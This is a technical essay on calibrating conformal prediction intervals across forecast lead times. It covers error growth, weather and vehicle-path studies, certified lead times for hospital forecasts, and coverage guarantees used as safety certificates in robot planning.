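Intervals that the utility calibrates separately at each lead time can stay close to 90% coverage a month ahead while growing steadily wider, because a coverage guarantee doesn't limit width. Eventually an interval is so wide that a table of past demand would be just as informative. When that happens depends on how fast the forecaster's errors grow, so calibration can't delay it.

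Coverage itself usually fails for a different reason, which is that the calibration errors come from the wrong lead times.

### Three ways for errors to grow

Suppose demand's deviation from its seasonal norm follows a stable autoregression. Each day's deviation is 0.9 times the previous day's plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast $h$ days ahead is $0.9^h$ times today's deviation, and its error has variance

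$$1+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{2(h-1)}=\frac{1-0.81^h}{0.19}.$$

Multiplying the square root of this variance by 1.645 gives the half-width of a 90% interval, which is 1.65 at one day, 3.05 at five and 3.75 at twenty. The half-width approaches a limit of 3.77, set by the climatological spread. The utility would need that half-width if it knew nothing about current demand and always forecast the seasonal norm. The interval reaches 90% of the limit after eight days.

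If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.9, the series is a random walk. The error variance is then $h$ and the half-width is $1.645\sqrt h$, which is 7.36 at twenty days and 16.4 at a hundred. The half-width grows without limit because a random walk has no long-run distribution.

Chaotic systems behave differently again. They can be fully deterministic, but nearby starting states separate at an exponential rate. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate, and *Physics-Informed Long Short-Term Memory for Forecasting and Reconstruction of Chaos* (2023) gives $1/\lambda$ as an estimate of how far ahead such a system is predictable. A small initial error $\delta$ grows to roughly $\delta e^{\lambda h}$. If the user can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the usable lead time is

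$$h=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds $\ln(10)/\lambda$, or about $2.3/\lambda$, to the usable lead time. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount but is probably much harder to achieve. The error grows exponentially until it is comparable to the system's normal range, then levels off.

The table compares the 90% half-widths, using a logistic curve for the chaotic system. The curve starts at 1% or 0.1% of its ceiling, which is the same as the autoregression's. It grows exponentially at first, with $\lambda=0.35$, so small errors double about every two steps, and then it flattens.

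| Lead time | Autoregression (0.9) | Random walk | Chaotic system | Chaotic system, ten times better start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.68 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 5.20 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 7.36 | 3.46 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 3.77 | 11.63 | 3.77 | 3.77 |

At ten steps the chaotic system's interval is about a quarter as wide as the autoregression's, and at twenty it is nearly as wide. With the better starting point, the half-width reaches half the ceiling at step 20 instead of about step 13. By step 50 the starting point makes no difference.

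The logarithmic rule also seems to hold for learned models. *Certified World Models* (2026) tested it on a model trained to imitate the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. In one training run, the usable lead time was almost exactly linear in $\ln(1/\delta)$ ($R^2 = 0.995$), and the slope matched the known Lyapunov exponent. Two other runs also passed the test. These results show how errors grow in one small system, and provide little evidence about the coverage of prediction intervals.

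In an early stretch of one run of the experiment, errors grew at a rate of about 3.7, roughly four times the long-run exponent of the Lorenz system. Growth rates in chaotic systems vary with the starting state, so an interval with one width per lead time can have exactly 90% marginal coverage and still be too wide after predictable starts and too narrow after unpredictable ones.

### When an interval exceeds the ceiling

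The ceiling of 3.77 applies to the best possible forecast, which moves towards the norm as it loses predictive information. Other forecasts can do worse than climatology. If the utility always forecasts that today's deviation will persist, its error at long lead times is the difference between two nearly independent deviations. The error variance approaches twice the climatological variance, and the 90% half-width approaches 5.34. The error variance also approaches this level for a single simulation of a chaotic system that has run long enough to lose its connection to the starting state. Averaging many simulations removes most of the excess.

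Weather forecasts can become worse within ten days than climatology, a forecast based only on historical averages. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (Mariya, 2026) puts 90% intervals around global temperature forecasts at eight lead times from six hours to ten days. The forecasts came from a small neural network and HRES, an operational forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Mariya calibrated the intervals separately for each grid cell and lead time, using 730 daily forecasts from 2017 and 2018, and tested them on 1,086 forecasts from the next three years. The table compares each forecaster's root-mean-square error with that of climatology based on 1979–2015 averages.

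| Lead time | HRES error as share of climatological error | Network error as share of climatological error | Network interval width | Network interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 28% | 52% | 3.40 K | 89.7% |
| 5 days | 51% | 100% | 6.37 K | 89.3% |
| 10 days | 99% | 109% | 6.95 K | 89.3% |

As lead time grew from one day to ten, the network's intervals doubled in width while their coverage barely changed. Most of the widening occurred in the first five days, and by then the network was no better than climatology. An interval around the climatological forecast with the same ratio of width to error would be about 6.4 K wide, so the network's ten-day interval is probably wider than one a user could get from climatology alone.

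HRES remained useful for longer. Its error doubled from 0.88 to 1.75 K between day three and day seven, and reached the climatological level at about day ten. If errors of every size grew exponentially at that rate, reducing the initial error tenfold would add 13 days of usable forecasts. The real gain would probably be far smaller, because small-scale errors grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

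Coverage isn't always worst at the longest lead times. With separate calibration, HRES coverage was 87.6% at six hours and between 90.3% and 91.0% at five to seven days. Six-hour coverage fell from 88.6% in 2019 to 86.4% in 2021. The forecasting centre upgraded HRES several times during the calibration and test periods, so past short-range errors may have been a poor guide to later ones, although Mariya did not test this explanation.

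### What the average coverage leaves out

Even when average coverage stays the same, misses can become more clustered as lead time grows. In Mariya's tests of the network, a grid cell whose one-day interval missed had a 20% chance of missing again the next day. That chance rose to 39% at five days and 44% at ten, compared with about 11% when Mariya shuffled the days. Misses also tended to occur in many places on the same day. The share of days on which the intervals covered less than 88% of the globe rose from 13% at a lead time of one day to 27% at ten.

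Some of this clustering is unavoidable because forecasts issued on consecutive days overlap more at longer lead times. Mariya suggests that a miss at long lead times mainly reflects an unusual temperature, which may last for days.

Stronger dependence also makes recent errors less informative. When Mariya calibrated on only the latest 90 errors, coverage was 89.4% at one day, 88.5% at five and 87.9% at ten. This decline fits the earlier results on overlap, but changing seasons probably contributed. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) received outcomes with the same delays and kept average coverage at about 90% for all three lead times. Its misses were about as clustered as the other methods'.

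These results come from one variable on a coarse grid, with cells about 600 kilometres wide at the equator. Average coverage in larger models is consistent with them. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini et al., 2026) examined three leading weather models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. Each produces an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The study used the range from the ensemble's 5th to 95th percentile as a 90% interval for temperature or precipitation.

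These raw intervals mostly covered the outcome less often than intended. Part of the shortfall comes from the limited number of ensemble members, the same kind of finite-sample effect that the "+1" in the conformal formula corrects. AIFS-ENS had 25 members, and under the usual interpolation rule the central 90% of 25 members covers the outcome only about 83% of the time, even if the outcome behaves exactly like another member. With 51 members, coverage rises to about 87%.

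Asch and colleagues then ran an online correction based on ACI separately for each lead time, variable and grid point, updating it only once the outcome was known. Coverage came close to the target at lead times from 1 to 15 days. They report that it was within 0.1 percentage points of the target after about a month. This must be an average over many grid points, because a month of daily forecasts at one location is far too short to measure coverage that closely. A standard accuracy score for the whole forecast distribution hardly changed, so the correction did not work by making the intervals extremely wide.

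At a lead time of five days, coverage was still below target on days when the weather exceeded the 95th percentile of climatology, especially for precipitation. Asch and colleagues note that the guarantee does not apply to such days. Even for a perfect forecaster, coverage on these extremes must fall to zero at long lead times. Once no forecast skill remains, the ideal central 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th climatological percentile, so it covers 90% of all outcomes but none above the 95th. A user who cares about heat waves would learn more from an upper limit at a higher level, such as 99%.

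### Vehicle paths and other widening forecasts

Vehicle forecasts widen much faster over the lead times researchers usually test. In *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle at an intersection that turned left, turned right or went straight with equal probability. Their forecaster extrapolated from the last half second of movement, holding speed and rate of turn constant. They calibrated separately at 0.2, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, using 2,000 independent paths and a 95% coverage target, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

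The simplest prediction set was a circle around the forecast position. Its average coverage was 95.0% at all three lead times, but its area grew by a factor of 150,000 between 0.2 and 3 seconds and by another factor of 8.6 between 3 and 5 seconds. The radius therefore grew by factors of about 390 and 2.9, slightly faster than the square of the lead time. This is plausible for a forecaster that cannot predict turns, because a steady sideways acceleration moves a vehicle off its expected path by a distance proportional to time squared.

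The errors also split as lead time grew, from one compact group at 0.2 seconds to three groups at 3 and 5 seconds, presumably one for each driving choice. A circle large enough to hold all three groups contains a lot of empty road. Lützow and colleagues compared the circle with a single ellipse and with a union of three ellipses.

| Lead time | Area of circle | Area of ellipse | Area of three ellipses |
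|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.000046 | 0.000047 | 0.000449 |
| 3 seconds | 6.96 | 5.08 | 2.03 |
| 5 seconds | 60.1 | 28.0 | 21.9 |

At 5 seconds, the three ellipses had about a third of the circle's area. At 0.2 seconds, their average area was ten times larger than the circle's because the fit failed badly in 29 of the 500 runs. The best shape therefore depends on the lead time. A poor shape can cause some of the precision loss at longer lead times, but the three ellipses still grew elevenfold between 3 and 5 seconds.

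Three lead times are too few to establish how the prediction sets grow with lead time, and the experiment ended before any levelling off was visible. The vehicle paths were also designed to be independent, so a set calibrated on them might have much lower coverage on a real road, where drivers respond to each other.

Studies in other fields also report that coverage holds steady while intervals widen, though usually in less detail. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) applied conformal calibration to five predictors of medical measurements. Coverage met the target, and the average interval widened as more time passed since a patient's last measurement. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) inferred the equations of chaotic systems from data. It reports that intervals reached their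 target coverage on the Lorenz system and two others, and were wider for longer forecasts or more complex systems. Neither paper shows how close the intervals came to the climatological ceiling, so there is still little evidence on useful lead times in chaotic systems.

### One threshold for every lead time

A user with little data might combine the errors from all lead times and calculate one threshold, which gives the intended coverage on average but too much at easier lead times and too little at harder ones. Suppose half of the lead times have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half have a standard deviation of 3. Separate 90% half-widths would be 1.65 and 4.93. The pooled half-width is about 3.85, which covers 99.99% of outcomes at the easier lead times and 80% at the harder ones, for an average of 90%.

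Pooled intervals are also more than twice as wide as necessary at the easier lead times, and on average they are 17% wider than separately calibrated ones.

Pooling errors across lead times distorts coverage more when errors grow more with lead time. For the autoregression with coefficient 0.9, pooling lead times 1 to 20 gives coverage of 99.9% at one step and 86% at twenty. Its error spread is nearly constant after the first eight steps, so most of the pooled errors are of similar size. A random walk's error spread keeps growing, so pooling distorts its coverage more.

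The pooled guarantee applies to a forecast whose lead time is drawn at random in the same proportions as in the calibration data. Users rarely need that kind of guarantee. If the utility buys fuel using only the seven-day forecast, for example, it gains nothing from the extra coverage at one day.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert (2026), in *SAGA*, pooled lead times in this way when they forecast the annual earnings of Swedish workers one to thirty years ahead. Their main procedure combines calibration scores from every forecast year. In an appendix, they note that the error variance changes with lead time and describe a version with a separate threshold for each lead time. They report 90.3% coverage ten years ahead for a 90% target, but coverage could still have been too high at one year or too low later. Pooling may do less harm here than it would with raw errors, because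 the threshold adjusts quantile forecasts whose spread can already grow with lead time.

Published comparisons of pooled and separate thresholds on the same forecasts seem to be rare. In a close parallel, Mariya's experiment pooled errors over locations but kept one threshold per lead time. Coverage averaged about 94% over the globe, but was too high in the tropics and fell to about 70% in large regions farther from the equator. The pooled intervals were also 42% to 55% wider on average than separate ones.

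Pooling is reasonable if the user first scales the errors by lead time, as in the whole-path scores, and the distribution of the scaled errors has the same shape at every lead time. Lützow and colleagues' vehicle errors did not meet that condition.

### Calibrating on one-step errors

The most damaging shortcut is to calibrate an interval on one-step errors alone and use it at longer lead times. A half-width of 1.65 covers 90% of outcomes at one step in both the autoregression and the random walk. At five steps it covers 63% in the autoregression and 54% in the random walk, and at twenty steps it covers 53% and 29%. Coverage in the autoregression levels off as the spread of the errors approaches its ceiling, but in the random walk it keeps falling towards zero.

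Users sometimes multiply the one-step width by $\sqrt h$, which is correct for a random walk with independent shocks. For the autoregression, this makes the twenty-step interval almost twice as wide as necessary and gives 99.9% coverage. In the chaotic example, it gives about 23% coverage at ten steps, assuming normal errors. Users therefore need to know how errors grow before choosing a scaling rule. Calibrating each lead time directly avoids the need for such a rule.

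Many neural forecasters learn to predict a few steps ahead, then feed their predictions back in to forecast further. In *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026) tested such models on four simulated systems, including turbulent flow and a quantum fluid. They compared ensembles trained on a score that rewards accuracy and suitable spread with generative models that work in a compressed representation of the data. The ensembles' uncorrected intervals usually had better coverage, both for single predictions and when the models ran on their own output. The simulations are deterministic, so most of the uncertainty came from the learned models. Calibration on single predictions from true starting states would not measure how the models' errors build up.

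The reverse mismatch is also possible. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* points out that predictors used in control and monitoring often restart from the latest measurement. A threshold calibrated on long uninterrupted forecasts would usually make their intervals too wide.

One-step calibration may explain part of the results in Sabashvili's 2026 benchmark of monthly sales forecasts. Every method used an automatically selected ARIMA model, a standard type of time-series model. Five methods reached the 90% coverage target, including multi-step split conformal prediction and the ARIMA model's own error formula, which both set a different interval width for each month. EnbPI, SPCI and the conformal method built into Nixtla's forecasting software fell short, and SPCI had the lowest coverage.

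Sabashvili describes SPCI as producing intervals one step ahead and EnbPI as calibrating on residuals that don't depend on lead time. If the benchmark used these residuals unchanged for forecasts 12 months ahead, the calculations above would predict low coverage. Sabashvili instead suggests that the two methods rely too heavily on assumptions about mixing and the behaviour of residuals. Both explanations could be right, but neither obviously accounts for the results of the Nixtla method, which calibrates on errors from several past forecasting periods.

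Coverage for each month would help to separate these explanations, because one-step calibration should do well in the first month and worse later. The benchmark reports only averages over the 12 months. The advantage of separate thresholds in the combined score for width and misses was also hard to detect. A first round of tests found no significant difference between separate thresholds, ACI and the ARIMA formula, and a ranking emerged only after Sabashvili added more series.

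### Beyond the longest calibrated lead time

If the utility has recorded only seven-day forecasts, it has no calibration errors for day thirty. The conformal formula then returns an infinite interval, which is correct because, without assumptions about the process, the errors up to day seven don't rule out a much larger error later.

Extending the curve of past widths is such an assumption, and the early part of the curve can be a poor guide to the rest. For example, a random walk and an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.99 have 90% half-widths of 3.68 and 3.61 at five steps, and 7.4 and 6.7 at twenty. With a few hundred overlapping forecasts, the utility could hardly distinguish the two, but at 200 steps the half-widths are 23.3 and 11.6.

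If the utility assumed a random walk, its intervals would be too wide, which is at least the cautious error. In a chaotic system, the same assumption can make them too narrow. In the example with $\lambda=0.35$, if a user calibrates at five steps and then widens the interval with the square root of lead time, the interval at twenty steps would cover only about 16% of outcomes.

A model can forecast at lead times too long for the available data to calibrate or test, as in the Swedish earnings study. The study forecasts earnings up to 30 years ahead from a person's first ten recorded years, which can begin at age 16, but its register ends in 2022. For someone born in 1980, the earliest birth year in the calibration group, ten years of records from age 16 end in 2005, so the longest lead time with a known outcome is 17 years. The test group is younger, and someone born in 1983 with records from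 age 16 would not reach the 20-year lead time until 2028.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert acknowledge that they cannot check forecasts beyond 2022 against actual earnings. But they report 20-year errors for this test group, and it is unclear how they could have calculated them, so those figures are weak evidence about long lead times.

For a stationary series, the utility can fall back on climatology, forecasting the seasonal norm at every lead time and calibrating on past deviations from that norm. Those deviations have the same distribution at every lead time, so the utility doesn't need a record of thirty-day forecasts, only a record of demand long enough to represent its usual range. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.9, the half-width is 3.77 at every lead time, only slightly larger than that of the best possible twenty-day interval. This method fails for a random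 walk because the range of past values does not limit future ones.

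## How can the longest trustworthy lead time be chosen without losing the guarantee?

A user can fix the largest acceptable error, $w$, and ask how far ahead the forecasts stay within it, instead of asking how wide the interval is at each lead time. Suppose the hospital can plan its night staffing around heart-rate forecasts that are wrong by at most 15 beats per minute. It has complete 24-hour paths for earlier patients, which we take to be independent, and wants to know how many hours of the next forecast it can use. Choosing the longest lead time at which past errors rarely exceeded 15 favours lead times where the errors happened to be small.

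### Why the best-looking lead time is biased

Suppose the hospital accepts a 10% chance of a larger error, but the true chance is 12% at every hour, so no hour qualifies. With 99 patients, any given hour still has nine or fewer such errors about 24% of the time, which makes it look acceptable. If errors at different hours are independent, at least one hour almost certainly looks acceptable by chance, and the last one that does is typically around hour 22. Real errors are correlated within a path, which leaves fewer independent chances for this to happen but doesn't remove the problem.

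*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) chooses a lead time in this way for air-pollution forecasts. It defines a model's predictability horizon as the longest lead time, up to seven days, at which the model beat a forecast that repeats the latest value. If a model had no real advantage on any day, and its measured advantage on the seventh day were equally likely to be positive or negative, its horizon would be seven days half the time. The paper presents the horizon as an operational summary rather than a theoretical limit, but a planner could easily overinterpret it.

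Most of this bias disappears if a path counts as failed from its first large error onwards. Let $T_i$ be the first hour at which the error on path $i$ exceeds $w$. The number of paths with $T_i\le h$ never falls as $h$ increases, so a late hour that happens to have few large errors can't offset earlier failures. This definition also suits a plan that relies on every forecast up to hour $h$.

Some bias remains if the hospital picks the longest lead time with an observed failure rate of at most 5%. Suppose it has 500 calibration paths and accepts a 5% failure probability, and the true probability first rises slightly above 5% at hour 10. In about 55% of calibration sets, at most 25 paths will have failed by hour 10, so the hospital will pick a lead time that is too long.

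### A lower bound on the time of first failure

The first valid procedure treats the failure time as the quantity to predict. It sorts the failure times of the $n$ calibration paths from earliest to latest and sets $L$ to the one in position $k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $L$ is the 10th smallest failure time. If $L=9$, the hospital uses the first eight hours of the forecast.

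The proof is the usual one by ranks. The next path fails too early exactly when $T_{n+1}<L$. Its failure time is then among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$, however we break ties. If the paths are exchangeable, this has probability at most $k/(n+1)$, so

$$P(T_{n+1}\ge L)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

For the hospital, $k/(n+1)$ is 10/100.

Some paths stay within the tolerance for all 24 recorded hours. The hospital can give them a failure time of 25, because the proof depends only on the order of the times and any later failure comes after all the recorded ones. If fewer than ten of the 99 paths fail, $L$ is 25 and the hospital can use the whole forecast, but it learns nothing about hour 25.

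Records of different lengths are harder to handle. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) study the same problem for patients' survival times in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*. A valid lower bound on whichever comes first, the failure or the end of the record, is also a valid lower bound on the failure time. The hospital could therefore treat a patient who left after ten hours without a failure as if the forecast had failed at hour 11. This preserves the guarantee but can make the lead time much shorter than necessary. If failure times and record lengths are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, even the best such bound is half as long as it could be. Candès and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this conservatism if it must work for every distribution in which the two times are independent given the patient's known characteristics.

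Their solution is to keep only records of at least a chosen length, say 12 hours, and reweight the remaining patients to represent everyone. This requires a good estimate of each patient's chance of having a record that long. It also requires every patient's record length, which the hospital has because recording continues after a forecast fails. The independence assumption is more doubtful, since patients with steady heart rates may both leave early and be easy to forecast. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the minimum length vary from patient to patient. Coverage is then nearly exact if the user estimates either the record lengths or the failure-time quantiles well.

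The bound can also differ between patients. The hospital would train a model to predict the failure time from what it knows at the end of the operation, measure how much the model overestimated that time for each calibration patient, and subtract the conformal threshold of those overestimates from each new prediction. The guarantee is still an average over all patients, so if the ward relaxes monitoring only for patients with the longest predicted times, it may select many of the overestimates. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) reports that 90% intervals for house prices covered only 61.5% of prices among the houses chosen by a selection rule.

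A ward may also want to extend the lead time as the night goes on. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) recalibrates on cases that have survived as long as the current one. If six of the 99 paths have failed by hour 6, 93 remain, and the hospital takes the 9th smallest of their failure times, which is the 15th smallest overall. But each extension carries its own 10% risk, so the guarantee doesn't cover a plan that the ward keeps extending.

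### Testing lead times in order

The second procedure comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, a general method for choosing a setting of a predictive system while controlling its error rate. Here the setting is the lead time. For each hour $h$, the hospital tests the hypothesis that more than a fraction $\alpha$ of all paths fail by then. If $K_h$ of the $n$ calibration paths have failed, the p-value is

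$$p_h=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le K_h\big),$$

the chance of seeing so few failures if the true failure probability were exactly $\alpha$. The hospital starts at hour 1 and moves forward while $p_h\le\delta$. It stops at the first hour that doesn't pass and uses the one before.

With 500 paths and $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, 16 failures give a p-value of 3.4% and 17 give 5.6%. The hospital can therefore choose a lead time up to the last hour by which at most 16 paths have failed.

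Running 24 tests would normally require a correction, but fixed-sequence testing avoids it. Let $h^*$ be the first hour at which the true failure probability exceeds $\alpha$. To choose too long a lead time, the hospital would have to pass the test at $h^*$, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. Later tests add no risk because the hospital reaches them only after passing the test at $h^*$. A Bonferroni correction for 24 tests would allow only 11 failures.

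The user must fix the order of the tests without looking at the calibration data, which is easy for lead times. The order can still be poor if the hospital tests each hour's errors separately instead of counting first failures. For example, if hour 3 is unusually hard to forecast because the anaesthetic is wearing off, testing stops there even if later hours are fine. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if the user splits $\delta$ among them. Starting at hours 1 and 4 with 2.5% each lowers the number of large errors allowed per hour only from 16 to 15. But because each hour is tested separately, the result covers individual hours, not the whole path.

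In a simulation, Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 1,000 settings between 0 and 1, across which the risk first fell and then rose, and looked for the largest setting with a risk below 15%. Choosing by observed risk alone gave 0.67, but they note that this method does not control the true risk. Fixed-sequence testing gave 0.53, and Bonferroni certified none of the settings.

### What the two procedures promise

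Because failures accumulate, both procedures sort the same failure times and stop just before one of them. With 500 paths and $\alpha=0.05$, the conformal bound stops before the 25th failure and fixed-sequence testing before the 17th. The table compares both with the uncorrected choice. The last column gives the maximum probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a lead time whose true failure probability exceeds 5%.

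| Rule | Failures allowed | Average failure probability, at most | Chance of choosing too long a lead time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate of at most 5% | 25 | 5.2% | 55% |
| Conformal bound | 24 | 5.0% | 47% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 16 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Bonferroni over 24 hours | 11 | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal bound is barely stricter than the uncorrected choice. That is enough for a marginal guarantee, but fixed-sequence testing seems better for a hospital that will use one calibration set for years. The same difference appeared in practice in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), where the conformal failure predictors met their target on average but many individual predictors did not.

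The stronger guarantee needs more data. At a 5% failure level, the conformal bound needs at least 19 paths to certify anything, while the binomial test needs at least 59, even if none of them fails. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) says that a high-confidence guarantee at failure level $\alpha$ requires a number of samples of order $1/\alpha^2$, compared with $1/\alpha$ for a conformal one. The gap is smaller here because, with no failures, the binomial test needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha$ paths, which is also of order $1/\alpha$.

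### When the paths depend on each other

The utility has only one series, and its nightly paths overlap. The conformal bound loses fairly little coverage as a result, because Barber and Pananjady's result for stationary series applies to failure times like any other score. The binomial test can be affected much more. Suppose again that each event determines whether seven consecutive forecasts fail, so that 497 nightly paths contain only 71 independent results. If the true failure probability is just above 5%, the utility will see at most 16 failures about 30% of the time, so the risk of a false certification is about 30% instead of the nominal 5%.

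Using only separate paths reduces the dependence but leaves little data. To certify seven days at this level, the utility can have at most three failures among its 156 separate seven-day paths. Its 36 separate thirty-day paths are too few to certify thirty days at this level, even if none fail.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which errors in repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.45. One of its bounds adjusts for this by dividing both the number of cases and the number of errors by the number of answers per question. If the hospital took five windows of data from each of 100 patients and 15 of the 500 windows failed, the ordinary test would give a p-value of 2%. Dividing both counts by five would leave 3 failures in 100 and raise the p-value to 26%.

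Under drift, neither procedure is valid, but the utility could adjust the lead time online by running adaptive conformal inference on the failure times and shortening the lead time after each failure. A lead time of zero can't fail, so it plays the role of the infinite interval in the original proof. With the earlier settings and paths of up to thirty days, the same argument limits the excess failures to about 50, however long the record. This extension is derived here, and like the original it guarantees only a long-run frequency.

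### A tolerance chosen after seeing the results

Suppose the hospital can certify only six hours with a tolerance of 15 beats per minute, and then finds that a tolerance of 18 would let it certify eleven. If it switches to 18 for that reason, the guarantee no longer holds, because the hospital has searched over tolerances as well as hours.

The guarantee holds if the hospital fixes the tolerance and searches for the lead time, or fixes the lead time and searches for the tolerance, as the whole-path bands did. It may no longer hold if the hospital looks at every combination and picks the most attractive pair. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that, for fixed-sequence tests in general, choosing among several sequences by their calibration results requires a further correction or fresh data. If the hospital lists ten tolerances in advance and gives each a tenth of $\delta$, the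 number of failures allowed falls from 16 to 12 in 500 paths. If it uses half of the paths to choose a pair and tests only that pair on the other 250, it can allow six failures, the same rate as 12 in 500.

A joint band makes this search unnecessary. If a band contains the whole path with probability 90%, the hospital can pick any tolerance afterwards and use the forecast for as long as the band's half-width stays below it. Whenever the path is inside the band, the error over those hours is within the tolerance, whichever one the hospital picked. However, the lead time is shorter. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation that grows by one beat per minute each hour. With a tolerance of 15 beats per minute and plenty of data, the failure-time bound gives a lead time of seven hours and a 24-hour band gives five.

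*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) solves a related problem for independent data. Its prediction sets are valid at all miscoverage levels at once, so an analyst who sees that the 95% set is too wide can switch to the 80% set.

### Published methods that adapt the horizon

The closest published method to the failure-time bound is for world models, which are learned simulators that robots use to predict the consequences of their actions. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, first estimates the error after $h$ steps from the one-step error $\hat\delta$ and the error growth rate $\hat\lambda$:

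$$\widehat{\text{Err}}(h)=\hat\delta\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}e^{\hat\lambda t}.$$

The raw horizon is the largest $h$ at which the error curve stays within the tolerance. For a tolerance of five one-step errors, that is five steps if errors add up without growing and three if they grow at the rate $\hat\lambda=0.35$. Wang then audits the models on held-out episodes. For each audit, Wang finds the smallest factor of at least 1 that, when multiplied by the error curve, keeps the predicted horizon from exceeding the measured one. Multiplying the next error curve by the conformal quantile of these factors gives the certified horizon. If the audits are exchangeable, the certified horizon is at most the measured one with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

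In 50 audits, the certified horizon was never too long, which puts a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the violation rate if the audits are independent. The typical certified horizon was 67% of the measured one. But every factor was exactly 1, so the calibration confirmed a formula that was already cautious. The horizons were also at most eight steps, and Wang had excluded 25 of 75 audits as unstable or hard to reproduce before checking for violations. When Wang broke exchangeability by calibrating one ordinary model on a single range of orientations, its horizon was too long in 40% of the tests at other orientations.

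Planners can also vary the horizon when the prediction regions hold jointly. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) scores each calibration path by its largest scaled error over all forecast origins and lead times. One threshold then covers every forecast a robot makes during a task, so the robot can use any lead time within the calibrated range.

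Non-statistical certificates can also set the horizon. *Certified World Models* derives one from how fast a learned model amplifies small disturbances. Because the calculation uses only the model, it bounds how errors grow inside the model but can't show whether the model has learned the wrong dynamics. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026) divides the allowed departure from a conserved quantity, such as energy, by the model's drift per step. The resulting horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a forecast can conserve energy perfectly and still put a planet in the wrong place on its orbit.

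Robots that execute several planned actions before taking a new observation face the same choice, and recent methods for them mostly use heuristics. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) stops where the predicted outcomes of different candidate plans start to diverge faster. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) checks longer and longer sequences and stops at the first score below 0.9. The procedure resembles fixed-sequence testing, but its scores are not p-values, so it doesn't bound how often the robot executes too many actions before observing again. *CheckVLA* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to interrupt a sequence. This controls the chance of interrupting a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures the robot misses, which a safety argument would need to limit.

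It is also unclear how much adaptive horizons help in practice. In *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a robot succeeded in 30.5% of 200 tasks when it shortened its horizon under uncertainty, and in 40% when it almost always executed 15 of the 16 planned actions.

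## When can a coverage guarantee serve as a safety certificate?

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy square, and a band contains the coming paths of all the pedestrians with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the robot's plan is safe for every path in the band, a collision can happen only when a pedestrian leaves the band. So

$$P(\text{harm up to }H)\ \le\ P(\text{path outside the band})\ \le\ \alpha .$$

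The robot may choose its plan after computing the band, because a plan that is safe for every path in the band is safe for the actual path whenever the band contains it. But the band needs joint coverage across all steps, not just coverage at each step.

### Planning around pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner on this inference. A neural network forecasts where each pedestrian will be, and conformal prediction gives a radius $C_h$ around the forecast at each lead time. A function $c(x,y)$ measures safety, for example the distance between robot position $x$ and pedestrian position $y$, minus half a metre. Moving the pedestrian by one metre changes $c$ by at most $L$, which is 1 in this example. The planner accepts only plans with

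$$c(x_h,\hat y_h)\ \ge\ L\,C_h .$$

If the pedestrian is within $C_h$ of the forecast, the actual value of $c$ is at least $LC_h-LC_h=0$, so the plan is safe. When the radius $C_h$ is 0.8 metres, the robot stays 1.3 metres from the forecast position.

The radii use a Bonferroni correction over the steps of the trip. If the robot follows its first plan to the end, the guarantee requires all the radii computed at the start to hold simultaneously. Lindemann and colleagues also let the robot replan at every step and carry out only the first move. Their proof for this case uses only the one-step radii, since each move was checked against one of them. The longer radii help the robot avoid positions from which no safe move remains, but the proof assumes that a safe plan always exists. Without that assumption, $\alpha$ limits only the probability of a collision on a trip where the planner always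 found a solution.

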